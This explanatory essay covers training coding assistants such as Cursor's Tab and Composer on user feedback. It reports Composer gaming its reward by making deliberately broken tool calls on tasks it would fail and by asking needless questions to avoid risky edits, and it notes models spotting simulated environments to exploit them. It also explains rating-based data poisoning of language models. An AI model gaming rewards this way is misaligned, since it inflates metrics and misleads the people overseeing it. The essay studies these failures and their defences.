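Tay's attackers could dictate what it said. Users who can only rate answers can gain similar control when a model is trained on their ratings. An attacker writes prompts that lead the model to produce a chosen answer at least some of the time, then rates that answer up and the correct one down. Training treats these ratings like any others and makes the chosen answer more likely. Because the model uses the same weights for everyone, the change can also affect the answers other users get when they ask ordinary questions about the same subject.

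*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Zephyr-7B, a small open model. The researchers simulated an attacker who controlled the prompts and the ratings but not the model's replies, and mixed the attacker's feedback with ordinary preference data. In the main experiments, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples. The researchers then questioned the retrained model without using the attacker's prompts.

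Before the attack, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards the rate was 51%, or 65% with a more targeted version of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who looked only at such scores would not have noticed the problem.

Adding honest feedback did little to protect the model. With 100 poisoned examples mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, it still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all push the weights in the same direction, while ordinary feedback is about other subjects and doesn't counteract them. A large user base may therefore protect a product less than it seems to, if nearly all of those users are asking about something else.

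The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. At the usual amounts of data, it went back to its original answers about the animal and the news, and even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the false material appeared in only 16% of answers. The exception was insecure code. After the standard attack, the model wrote code with a known security flaw in 60% of open-ended solutions. The researchers think this happened because the model could already write both the safe and the unsafe version, and it is easier to change which one a model tends to write than to overwrite what it has learned.

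These experiments show that the mechanism works, but not how easily someone could use it against a commercial product. The models were small, the researchers constructed the feedback logs themselves, and the training included no filter for suspicious users. The training method also mattered. With a second common method, the false statement appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones, much lower rates than the paper's claim of comparable effects suggests.

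With live training, an attacker could see within hours whether the ratings were working and adjust them, and each success would make the false answer easier to draw out again. But honest users would also start to see the false answer, and their rejections would make it less likely. This correction depends on users noticing the error. They would probably notice an absurd claim about an animal, but a programmer may well accept working code that has a security hole.

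### How much one account can count

Suppose 200 people each rate an answer once, and 60 rate it up and 140 down. With +1 for each approval and −1 for each disapproval, the total is −80 and the average reward is −0.4, so training makes the answer less likely. Now one account adds 300 upvotes:

$$\frac{-80 + 300}{200 + 300} = 0.44$$

A single person has reversed the verdict of 200. If the developer counts at most five ratings from any account, the result is

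$$\frac{-80 + 5}{200 + 5} \approx -0.37$$

and the attacker has barely moved it. Bringing the average up to zero takes 80 counted upvotes, which one account can supply without the cap. With the cap it takes 16 accounts, so the protection depends on how hard accounts are to get. It is stronger for a paid subscription than for a free website, and weak against a crowd of real people like the one that 4chan sent to Tay.

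The cap is also less effective on a subject that only the attacker raises. Five upvotes then give an average of +1, just as 300 would. They still move the weights less than 300 would, but no honest ratings oppose them. A developer can address this by ignoring ratings on a subject until enough different people have rated answers about it.

### What the defences cost honest users

Caps on how many ratings each user can contribute do the most harm to people with unusual needs. Ten programmers who work in a rare language and rate 30 suggestions each would give the model 300 examples of what they want. A cap of five ratings per person would leave 50, and requiring, say, 20 different raters for each subject would leave none. Capping each user's ratings of a single answer, instead of the user's total, keeps most of this data, but it also lets an attacker spread ratings over many slightly different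 answers.

Trust weights, which count some users' ratings more than others', carry a different risk. The filters for BlenderBot measured trust by how often a user disagreed with a model's predictions, and people can disagree honestly. Say the model predicts a typical user's ratings correctly 80% of the time, and a minority of users sincerely take the opposite view on four answers in ten. If the model's errors fall evenly, it will disagree with those users on

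$$0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.44$$

or 44% of ratings, against 20% for a typical user and 50% for someone who clicks at random. A threshold of 40% removes the random clickers and most of the minority together. In a live loop this could feed on itself, because the next model would learn from data without the minority's ratings, predict them even less well, and give their owners still less trust. Comparing users with a fixed set of paid labels would stop that drift, but would make the paid workers' tastes the standard for everyone.

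Anomaly detection flags unusual behaviour, such as a burst of ratings from new accounts or hundreds of nearly identical prompts, rather than particular opinions. It suits an attack like the one on Tay, which came suddenly from one forum. However, a class of students with the same assignment produces a similar burst, and so do users who all object at once to a bad update, which is when a developer most needs to hear from them. A patient attacker can avoid detection by spreading 100 ratings over several months. Developers can reduce the harm to honest users by having a person review unusual feedback instead of deleting it, though the review takes longer than a training cycle of a few hours allows.

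The last defence is to test each new checkpoint before release, as Cursor does with Composer. This can catch damage from any source, including habits such as flattery that ordinary users reward without meaning any harm. But tests only detect the problems their designers thought to check for, and Hillel and colleagues' poisoned models kept their general scores. Averages can also hide harm to a small group. If an update raises the accept rate by one percentage point for 98% of users and lowers it by 20 points for the other 2%, the overall rate rises by 0.58 points and the update passes. To catch this, the developer has to identify small groups, measure them separately, and wait longer to collect enough data on each.

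## Turning accepted and rejected code suggestions into a reward

Cursor's Tab model runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. It predicts the programmer's next action, which may be a nearby edit or a jump to another part of the code, and the editor shows the prediction if the model is confident enough. Jackson and colleagues reported in a post published by Cursor on 12 September 2025 that the model handles over 400 million requests a day.

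A wrong suggestion takes time to read and interrupts the programmer's thinking. A smarter model solves only part of this problem. A programmer who has just finished a function and opened a blank line could be about to write almost anything, and even a perfect model would have to guess. It is best to suggest nothing in such places, so Tab has to learn when to make a suggestion as well as what to suggest.

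### The separate filter

GitHub Copilot handled this with the filter that Parth Thakkar found in 2022. His analysis, *copilot internals*, identifies it as a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature and converts the total into a probability. The weights came with the editor extension, so Thakkar could read them. An opening parenthesis just before the cursor added 0.932 to the total, and a closing one subtracted 0.999, presumably because a programmer who has closed a parenthesis has often finished the expression. Changing the opening parenthesis to a closing one therefore divides the odds by about seven. With the other features unchanged, a score of 40% would fall to about 9%, below the 15% cutoff.

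In Thakkar's account, the extension computed the filter's score before contacting the language model and sent no request if the score was too low. Jackson and colleagues instead describe the filter as skipping suggestions. Filtering before the request saved computing time, but the score could not take into account the suggestion itself, which had not been generated yet.

In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) measured how much accuracy a filter loses by deciding before it can read the suggestion. They trained filters on about 169,000 Copilot suggestions shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft. A filter that could read the suggestion ranked an accepted one above a rejected one about 80% of the time, compared with 63% for a filter that couldn't. Guessing would give 50%. Their full system used both kinds of filter in sequence. On past data, it could have hidden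 25.3% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those.

Cursor chose not to add a filter because the Tab model already has a detailed internal representation of the code, which a small separate classifier lacks. Jackson and colleagues wanted to use that representation to stop the model from producing weak suggestions, so they needed a reward that could make showing no suggestion the better choice.

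### A reward with a threshold

Suppose the developer wants Tab to make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above some threshold $t$. The training system then gives $1-t$ for an acceptance, $-t$ for a rejection and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer would accept with probability $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

$$p(1-t) - (1-p)t = p - t$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is above $t$. Cursor's example sets $t$ at 0.25, so an acceptance earns 0.75 and a rejection costs 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.40 × 0.75 − 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15, so training makes the model more likely to show it. With a 10% chance the average is 0.10 × 0.75 − 0.90 × 0.25 = −0.15, and the model does better by staying silent. The simpler scheme of +1 and −1 amounts to a threshold of 50%, which would suppress many suggestions that programmers find worth a glance.

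The model never has to output a probability. Jackson and colleagues presume that it forms some internal estimate of whether the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%, but they leave that estimate to training, which applies these rewards through the policy-gradient formula.

Jackson and colleagues don't explain the choice of 25%, but Mozannar and colleagues' analysis of programmers' time gives a way to think about it. Let $v$ be the time it takes to read a suggestion, $w$ the time to write the code by hand, and $e$ the time to fix up an accepted suggestion. Without a suggestion, the programmer spends $w$. With one, the average is $v + pe + (1-p)w$, ignoring any wait for the suggestion to appear. The suggestion therefore saves

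$$p(w - e) - v$$

which is positive when $p$ exceeds $v/(w-e)$. If reading takes 3 seconds and an acceptance saves 12, the threshold is 25%. With $t = v/(w-e)$, the saving equals $(w-e)(p-t)$. Cursor's simple reward is thus proportional to the time saved, provided every suggestion takes equally long to read and saves the same amount of work.

Suggestions differ in how long they take to read and how much time they save, so a fixed threshold can suppress useful ones. A ten-line suggestion that takes 6 seconds to read and saves a minute if accepted is worth showing at a 15% chance of acceptance, since it saves 3 seconds on average, but a threshold of 25% would suppress it. The reward Cursor actually uses accounts for the suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code and making further suggestions, though Jackson and colleagues don't give the formula. Estimating the reading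 time and the time saved directly would be difficult. Mozannar and colleagues' best model explained only 13% of the variation in how long programmers spent checking a suggestion.

The right threshold also depends on the programmer. *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness* (Steenhoek and Abdullaev, 2026) reports that some developers asked Copilot for fewer suggestions and others asked for more, so no single default could satisfy everyone. Copilot now offers three modes, each of which would correspond to a different value of $t$.

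Silence earns 0 whatever the programmer would have done, so the model can't learn from it whether a suggestion would have been accepted. Suppose the model shows a suggestion with probability $q$ and otherwise shows nothing, and one weight controls $q$ through a logistic curve. The average gradient for that weight is $q(1-q)(p-t)$. For the suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance, this is 0.0375 when the model shows it half the time but only about 0.0015 when it shows it one time in a hundred. A model that has almost stopped making a useful suggestion is therefore very slow to start making it again.

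Separate filters have the same blind spot. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich et al., 2026) describes filters at JetBrains, which makes code editors. To collect unbiased data for a new filter, JetBrains has to turn off the old one, which makes the product noticeably worse for the users who supply the data.

### Why a step took up to two hours

Tab needs fresh responses for every step because an old log reflects the previous checkpoint's behaviour. Suppose one update trains Tab to withhold a certain kind of poor suggestion. The old log still holds thousands of rejections of such suggestions. Another step on the same log would penalise the model again for suggestions it no longer makes, and could make it withhold too many in similar places where users would welcome them.

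Cursor's cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours, probably not because of a shortage of responses. If requests came in evenly through the day, 25 to 33 million would arrive in that time, though many would produce no visible suggestion. Jackson and colleagues write that the cycle could be made much faster.

Cycles this short also make successive checkpoints hard to compare. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) found in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* that Copilot users in the United States accepted 21.2% of suggestions during weekday working hours and 23.5% at weekends. The difference came mostly from who was coding, because the hour explained little once they took each person's usual schedule into account. A checkpoint released on a Friday evening could therefore look about 10% better than its predecessor even if the two were equally good. To avoid this mistake, a developer has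 to run both versions at the same time on randomly assigned users.

### What the new model changed

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one it replaced, and its accept rate was 28% higher. Cursor's chart shows these as percentage improvements, so the 28% is most likely relative to the old rate, not a rise of 28 percentage points. Jackson and colleagues don't give the old rate. The table is based on the assumptions that the old rate was 30% and that the number of requests stayed the same.

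| | Suggestions shown | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| New model | 79 | 30.3 | 48.7 |

Programmers accept about 1% more suggestions than before and reject 30% fewer. The 1% doesn't depend on the assumed starting rate, because 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. With the example reward of 0.75 and −0.25, the total rises from 5 to 10.6, and nearly all of that improvement comes from fewer interruptions. Cursor set out to reduce interruptions, but a reader who sees only "28% higher" might expect the model to be writing much more useful code.

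Other developers have obtained very similar results without live training. One example is GitHub's Copilot model that suggests a programmer's next edit. GitHub trained it on editing sessions recorded from volunteers inside the company, and later added reinforcement learning in which a large reasoning model graded the suggestions. GitHub used users' reactions in A/B tests to choose which version to release, but not as rewards. The table below compares GitHub's reported results for two 2025 releases with those of Tab and of the filter that Mozannar and colleagues tested on past data. The last column is the product of the two before it, again assuming that the number of requests stays constant.

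| System | Suggestions shown | Accept rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot next edit, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot next edit, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
| Filter on past Copilot data | −25.3% | +26% | −6% |

The accept rate in the last row is recalculated from the filter's reported accuracy. The paper gives a slightly larger rise because its formula undercounts the acceptances the filter would have lost.

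Each system started from a different baseline, so the table is not a ranking of the methods. It does show that a developer can make suggestions rarer and more likely to be accepted without a live loop. Cursor's post compares the new Tab model only with the previous one, not with a filter or with a model trained in one batch on the same logs, so it doesn't show how much live training contributed. Live training may take less effort. GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer before it found one that beat the May model, whereas a live loop keeps adjusting a single model. But Jackson and colleagues don't report how many steps Tab needed or how many attempts failed.

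Both products have changed since then. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Is autocomplete (Tab) being developed or planned further?* calls the September post a big public update on the training pipeline but not "the final stop". In December 2026, Visual Studio Code's *Technical report on the unified GitHub Copilot inline suggestions model* introduced a single new model for Copilot's suggestions in the editor.

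### Does acceptance measure value?

Some evidence supports the accept rate. Ziegler and colleagues matched survey answers from 2,047 Copilot users with logs of their activity. Of all the measures they tried, the accept rate correlated best with how productive people felt. But the correlation was only 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between users. People can also misjudge their own productivity. De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues cite a study of early-2025 AI tools in which experienced developers thought the tools had made them 20% faster, when they had taken about 20% longer.

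*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether acceptance tracks performance and found that the less useful of two CodeLlama models had the higher accept rate. In the study, 243 programmers, mostly students, did a series of short coding tasks with help from one of several models or from none. They accepted 9% of the completions from CodeLlama-7b, a small open model, and 5% of those from the larger CodeLlama-34b. Programmers without AI took 400 seconds on average to finish a task. Those helped by the larger model, through either completions or chat, took 64 seconds less, while those helped by the smaller model took 10 seconds more.

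This is suggestive but not conclusive, because with around 30 people in each group, neither the difference in acceptance nor the 64-second saving was statistically significant. Acceptance was, however, a good guide to GPT-3.5, which had both the highest accept rate and the largest time saving. The programmers' comments help explain the larger CodeLlama's low rate. More than half complained that its completions missed the context, for instance by using the wrong programming language. Programmers can easily reject such completions at a glance, so they may lose little time to them.

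Programmers also don't always keep the code they accept. Sometimes they press Tab just to see a suggestion with proper colouring, then delete it. Copilot's extension therefore checked at intervals from 15 seconds to 10 minutes whether accepted code was still there. Among Ziegler and colleagues' users, on average 64% of accepted suggestions were untouched after 30 seconds. After 10 minutes, 46% were untouched and 76% were at least mostly unchanged. *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025), a study of Amazon's coding assistant, compared suggested lines with participants' final files and found that the share that survived rose from 39% in the first task to 66% in the third. In *The RealHumanEval*, accepted code from the larger CodeLlama lasted longer than code from the smaller one, so retention, unlike acceptance, agreed with the time measurements.

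A 10-minute retention check would fit easily into a two-hour training cycle, but it isn't clearly a better reward than acceptance. In the Copilot survey, every measure of retention predicted perceived productivity less well than acceptance did. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a rough template that the programmer rewrites can be more useful than a perfect but obvious line. Rejected suggestions can help too. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi, 2024) describes a suggestion that reminds the programmer of the right function but has the wrong arguments, and the threshold reward would score that suggestion as −0.25.

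Bugs are harder to deal with. The same paper cites studies in which the bugs that AI completions introduced were often subtler than usual and difficult to undo. If a programmer accepts a line with a subtle error and discovers it a week later, the line has already received a reward of 0.75, and it would also have passed a 10-minute check. The live loop trains on what looks right when the programmer reads it. A slower process could wait for test results or later corrections before assigning the reward.

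A reward for acceptance also favours suggestions that are short and easy. Take a two-line suggestion that a programmer would accept 40% of the time, which earns 0.15 on average under Cursor's example. Now let the model offer the lines one at a time. Say the programmer accepts the first line 60% of the time and, having done so, accepts the second two times in three, so that both lines still go in 40% of the time. The average reward becomes

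$$(0.60 - 0.25) + 0.60 \times (0.667 - 0.25) = 0.60$$

which is four times as much for nearly the same help. This may be one reason why Cursor's real reward includes the size of a suggestion and the suggestions that follow it.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues found this bias in a model trained to predict acceptance. They took 164 Python problems with known solutions, cut each solution off at every possible point, and checked which fragment the model rated highest. When the prompt already contained some code, the highest-rated fragment came from the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems, and was a single token for at least 40. They note that the model was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which may already have been short.

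GitHub had the same problem with Copilot. According to the company's *The road to better completions*, it originally optimised for the highest possible accept rate, but later realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It then began to optimise for the number of characters that programmers accept and keep, alongside other measures. Correcting the bias can create the opposite one. An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning favoured longer completions, and the model earned more reward by padding its code with comments until GitHub penalised them. In JetBrains' live tests, filters raised the accept rate by 33% to 48%, while the share of code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%. This hints at a trade-off, but with roughly 60 to 150 users in each group, the fall was not statistically significant.

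Finally, acceptance depends on the person as well as the suggestion. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to go to developers who had accepted many before. Training on acceptance would lead a model to suggest more to those developers and less to those who accept few, to the extent that it can tell the two groups apart by their code. That suits both groups if the frequent accepters benefit more from suggestions. If they are just less careful, the model would learn to make the most suggestions to the people least likely to catch its mistakes.

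### An open reconstruction

A month after Cursor's post, RLinf, an open-source reinforcement learning project, published its own version of the loop. This version uses Continue, an open coding assistant that runs in an editor, and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small open model. The developers modified Continue to report whether the programmer presses Tab within 10 seconds. Any other edit in that time counts as a rejection.

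RLinf also needs a training method that works with a single response per prompt. GRPO, a popular method for language models, compares several answers to the same prompt, but a programmer sees only one suggestion at a time. RLinf instead uses PPO without the second network that normally estimates the expected reward. Omitting that network makes each update noisier, and RLinf relies on PPO's limit on step size to keep training stable.

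The 10-second rule also counts some accepted suggestions as rejections. If a programmer takes 12 seconds to read a long suggestion and then accepts it, it still counts as a rejection. Long suggestions take longer to read, so the rule strengthens the bias towards short ones. The rule also treats ignoring a suggestion the same as dismissing it. JetBrains separately tracks dismissals, such as pressing Escape or clicking elsewhere, because they are more likely to indicate annoyance.

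RLinf did not have enough users to test the loop on real reactions, so it used DeepSeek-V3.1, a large language model, to score completions from 0 to 10. It used about 4,000 Python samples, 3,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. Training raised the small model's average test score from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 of a model from the same family with about twenty times as many parameters. But DeepSeek-V3.1 provided the scores for both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from the small model learning what DeepSeek-V3.1 scores highly. The larger model was not trained on those scores.

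RLinf's *Online RL for Code Completion Agent*, the project's instructions, describes two separate modes. One learns from programmers' acceptances and rejections as they work, and the other uses a language model to simulate that feedback. The published gain comes from simulated feedback. It shows that a small completion model can learn from a single score per suggestion, and the released code lets anyone connect an editor to a trainer in this way. RLinf's design requires an A/B test before deployment to find out whether real programmers would accept more of the trained model's suggestions, but the project's post doesn't report one.

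## Retraining a coding agent every few hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, works for several minutes on a written request such as "fix the login error". It searches the project, reads files, runs commands and edits code. The programmer then decides what to do with the result, and Cursor trains Composer on these decisions in a loop it calls real-time RL. In an account that Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026, Cursor says new versions can come as little as five hours apart.

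A programmer accepts or rejects a Tab suggestion within seconds, so the reaction clearly refers to that suggestion. An agent session is much longer. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which runs models for Cursor, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a session might take 50 rounds. In each round, the model writes something and may make tool calls, which ask the editor to read a file or run a command. If the programmer discards the work, the mistake could be in any of those rounds.

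### From users' reactions to a new checkpoint

In each cycle, software in the editor first records what people do after Composer responds. Jackson and colleagues write in the Composer post that most interactions are still short, so feedback on an edit arrives within an hour.

Cursor's data systems then collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint and reduce them to rewards. Cursor has not published the formula it uses. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital only that the company looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about a particular output. The rewards contain far less data than the text. If a session averages 50,000 tokens, two billion tokens contain 40,000 sessions, and each session may yield only a few numbers.

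The training system uses these rewards to adjust all of the model's weights. Jackson and colleagues say that the signal is noisy and that progress requires large batches. One reason is that the model gets only one attempt at each request, as in RLinf's loop. Dzhulgakov explains that in simulated training, the model can try the same task 16 or 128 times.

Suppose, for example, that half of all tasks are easy and Composer succeeds at 90% of them, while the other half are hard and it succeeds at 10%. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of a single reward is 0.25 around the overall average of 0.5, but only 0.09 around the average for its own task. Repeated attempts let the training system use each task's own average as the baseline. With one attempt per request, an update has to average out nearly three times as much noise, most of which comes from differences in how hard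 the requests are. A second network, like the one RLinf left out, could remove some of that noise.

The live loop is also slower than simulated training. One live cycle takes five hours, enough time for a simulated run to complete 20 to 60 steps of 5 to 15 minutes each. Cassano calls live training "pretty inefficient" for this reason. Because the data is on-policy, the training chips sit idle until users have reacted to the current checkpoint.

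Before release, Cursor runs regression tests on the new checkpoint to check that the update has not broken anything that used to work. One of these tests is CursorBench, which the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a collection of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. The median request is only 390 characters long, but the median reference solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks. In one task, an engineer complains that an operation shows as failed even though a later attempt succeeded, and the agent has to use server logs to trace the fault to a bug in a build tool.

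Cursor also tests how the agent handles ambiguous requests, interruptions, and questions it should answer without changing the code. Jackson and colleagues don't say which tests a live checkpoint must pass or how large a drop would block its release. CursorBench could also miss some regressions, because Cursor's engineers work mostly on Cursor's own software. A checkpoint that got worse at a language they rarely use might still pass.

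If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint. Copying the weights takes little of the five hours. Composer 2 has about a trillion parameters, but a training step changes them so little that the compressed differences take up a few gigabytes. Cassano says the live loop uses the same transfer method.

### What "behind Auto" means

Cursor's users can choose a model themselves or let the Auto setting choose. Cursor's 2025 documentation says Auto picks the model that best suits the task and is most reliable under current demand, and can switch models when it detects that the output has become worse. According to a forum reply, Auto doesn't always route requests to Composer 2 and sometimes uses more expensive models.

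Auto suits a live loop because its users have not asked for a particular model. Cursor can replace the checkpoint several times a day, or give different checkpoints to different users, without anyone changing a setting. According to a reply to Sounean in *Questions about Auto mode*, Cursor prompted people who reached a usage limit to upgrade, pay for extra use or switch to Auto. Auto's users may therefore not be typical, and some of the feedback may come from programmers who would have preferred another model. If Auto sends the hardest requests to other models, Composer also can't be trained on them.

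### The part of the environment that is hard to simulate

Jackson and colleagues begin their case for live data with the success of simulation. Coding agents learn mostly in artificial environments, which can be very realistic because a copy of a software project on a virtual computer behaves much like the original. A robot's surroundings are far harder to reproduce. For Composer 2, Cursor gave each practice session its own virtual machine, which could run a full development environment with a browser and was connected to a copy of the servers behind the real product.

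This copy does not include the programmer. A real user may ask for "a faster page" without saying which page, or reject working code because it adds a library the team dislikes. A developer can have another model play the user, but the agent then learns to satisfy that model instead of a real person. For example, if the model answers every question, the agent may learn to ask questions freely, whereas a real programmer would give up after the third. Live training removes this error because the agent learns from the people it works for.

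Cassano also says that a model can sometimes work out that it is in a fake environment and then try tricks it has learned for earning more reward there. This is an engineer's observation from an interview, with no figure for how often it happens. If it is common, part of what a model learns in simulation won't carry over to real work.

The regression tests still have this problem, even when the training data is live. Cursor runs CursorBench on the same platform as its simulated training, so a checkpoint that recognises the platform could perform better in the test than in a user's editor. But the platform also runs Cursor's cloud agents for real customers, so it is not a reliable sign that a checkpoint is being tested.

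The model still has to train in simulation first. Cassano points out that people won't use a bad model and so won't give feedback on it, so live training can only improve a model that is already good. A bad attempt during live training also ends up in a user's project, whereas in simulation it only wastes some computing time. Composer therefore learns to reason and use tools in simulation, and Dzhulgakov calls the live stage the cherry on top.

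### The results for Composer 1.5

Cursor reports one set of A/B test results, for Composer 1.5 behind Auto. Composer's edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency fell by 10.3%.

Jackson and colleagues don't report sample sizes, margins of error, or how long the test ran. They also don't explain how long an edit had to survive, how Cursor recognised a dissatisfied message, or exactly which version served as the comparison. The first two figures could be relative changes or percentage points, but the third, a fall in latency, can only be relative, so it is natural to read all three that way.

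The sample size matters because the effects are small. Let $p$ be the share of conversations with a dissatisfied follow-up and $\delta$ the difference a test has to detect. With $n$ conversations in each arm, that is, for each version, the difference between the two observed shares has a standard error of $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$. A test at the usual 5% significance level will detect a real difference 80% of the time if the difference is about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives a common rule of thumb:

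$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

Cursor doesn't publish the base rate, so assume it is 10%. A relative fall of 3.13% brings it to 9.687%, and $\delta$ is 0.00313:

$$n \approx \frac{16 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{0.00313^2} \approx 147{,}000$$

The test needs about 147,000 conversations per arm, or 294,000 in all. With only 10,000 per arm, two identical models would differ by at least this much nearly half the time. A product with 1,000 conversations a day would need almost ten months, while a very popular one might need only a day or two.

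The true number is probably higher, because some people complain often and others hardly ever, so conversations from the same person are not independent. If each user contributes 20 conversations and the correlation between them is 0.1, the requirement rises by a factor of $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$, to about 426,000 per arm.

Cursor can't check every checkpoint this way because, by the same formula, detecting an effect one-tenth as large takes 100 times as many conversations. If ten equal updates produced the 3.13% fall, confirming any one of them would take about 14.7 million conversations per arm, which would be very hard to collect in five hours. Cursor therefore has to rely on regression tests to rule out large failures in a single checkpoint, and it can tell whether the loop is improving the model only by comparing versions many checkpoints apart.

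Even a large test can mislead if Auto sends the two versions different work. Suppose that out of 100 conversations, 20 are hard and leave 30% of users dissatisfied, while 80 are easy and leave 5% dissatisfied. The overall dissatisfaction rate is 10%. If Auto diverts half of the hard conversations to another model, the rate among the remaining 90 is 7.8%, although Composer has not changed. Cursor can avoid this by comparing all users assigned to each version, including their conversations that another model handled. Jackson and colleagues don't say which conversations they counted.

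The three measures also don't capture later effects. An edit can persist because it is good or because nobody has looked at it closely. Shorter waits may mean that Composer skipped pointless steps or useful checks. A convincing test of long-term value would follow the two groups for months and compare bugs, reverted changes and maintenance time.

### Broken tool calls

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which Composer learned to avoid a bad reward without doing better work. In the first, Cursor originally discarded examples that contained an invalid tool call, such as a request for a tool that doesn't exist. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it.

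Training could encourage behaviour that was missing from the data because probabilities must add up to one. When training makes the other options less likely, the discarded option becomes more likely.

Take a hard task that Composer completes one time in five, with +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. A genuine attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. Say the model makes a genuine attempt 90% of the time and a broken call 10% of the time, and that a single weight controls the share of broken calls through a logistic curve. The gradient of the log-probability of a genuine attempt is then −0.1. The broken calls drop out of the data, so the genuine attempts determine the whole update:

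$$0.9 \times (-0.6) \times (-0.1) = 0.054$$

The result is positive, so broken calls become more likely. A step of size 1 raises their share of responses from 10% to about 10.5%, and after a little over 20 such steps the share reaches half. On an easy task with a 95% success rate, a genuine attempt earns an average reward of 0.9 and the update is −0.081, so broken calls become rarer. The model ends up making broken calls on the tasks it would otherwise have failed, which matches what Cursor saw.

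In a simulated run, the training system can avoid this by subtracting the average reward of the valid attempts at the same task. The rewards for those attempts then average zero, and the push towards broken calls disappears. A live loop has only one attempt per request, so it has no average to subtract.

Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. With a reward of −1 for each, the update in the example becomes

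$$0.054 + 0.1 \times (-1) \times 0.9 = -0.036$$

and broken calls become less likely. The penalty has to be worse than the average result of an honest attempt. A penalty of −0.5 would leave the update slightly positive, at 0.009, and the habit would keep growing on this task.

The same reasoning applies to simulated training. Some developers discard practice sessions that exceed a maximum length. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* cites work by Du and colleagues in which this made outputs grow too quickly, as would be expected if overlong failures go unpenalized. In small experiments, Cursor saw no benefit from discarding these sessions and kept them.

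Cursor later developed a more precise way to correct a bad tool call. *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that one error among hundreds of tool calls barely affects the final reward. To train Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a short hint at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools, and recorded how the hint changed the model's probabilities. It then trained the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint. This method corrects a single decision and does not depend on a user's reaction to the whole session.

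### Questions in place of edits

The second hack arose because part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. A response without an edit could not be penalized for bad code, so at one point Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits.

Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if not, while asking the user a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept earns −0.2 on average, so asking a question scores better, whether or not the answer would help.

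Some of these questions are worth asking. If the user's answer raises the edit's chance of surviving from 40% to 70%, the eventual edit's average reward rises by 0.6, to 0.4. But a second question that raises the chance from 70% to 72% adds only 0.04, and since questions carry no penalty, training favours that one too. Jackson and colleagues write that a quirk in their reward function meant the incentive never reversed, and that the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if they had not stepped in. They changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour but describe neither the quirk nor the new formula. In the example, a penalty of 0.1 per question would outweigh the gain from the second question but not the first.

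This hack can also raise a published measure, the share of edits that persist. In a hypothetical set of 100 requests, 70 lead to safe edits that persist 95% of the time and 30 lead to risky edits that persist half the time. If Composer always edits, 81.5 of its 100 edits persist. If it asks a question instead on half of the risky requests, 74 of 85 persist. The persistence rate rises from 81.5% to 87%, but users end up with fewer lasting edits. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether the A/B test came before or after the fix. The number of lasting edits per request would have shown whether a higher persistence rate came with fewer lasting edits.

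### Whether users expose the hacks

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training creates more opportunities for reward hacking, because the model can exploit a flaw at any stage from data collection to the reward formula. But they argue that it also makes hacks more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in simulation gets a higher score, while users who are trying to get work done will object, so each attempted hack serves as a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads by definition to a better model.

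That last statement is true, but reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture what users want. The rest of the argument holds for failures that users notice and the developer records. If Composer deletes a file the programmer needs, the programmer will complain or restore it, and either reaction can lower the reward. A simulated test that never checks for the file would miss the damage.

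Cursor's two cases give the argument less support. Composer's users must have noticed when it asked needless questions, but their annoyance did not correct the model. Cursor caught the problem by monitoring how often Composer made edits. A broken tool call on a hard task would have looked to users like an ordinary failure. Jackson and colleagues don't say that users' complaints exposed either hack.

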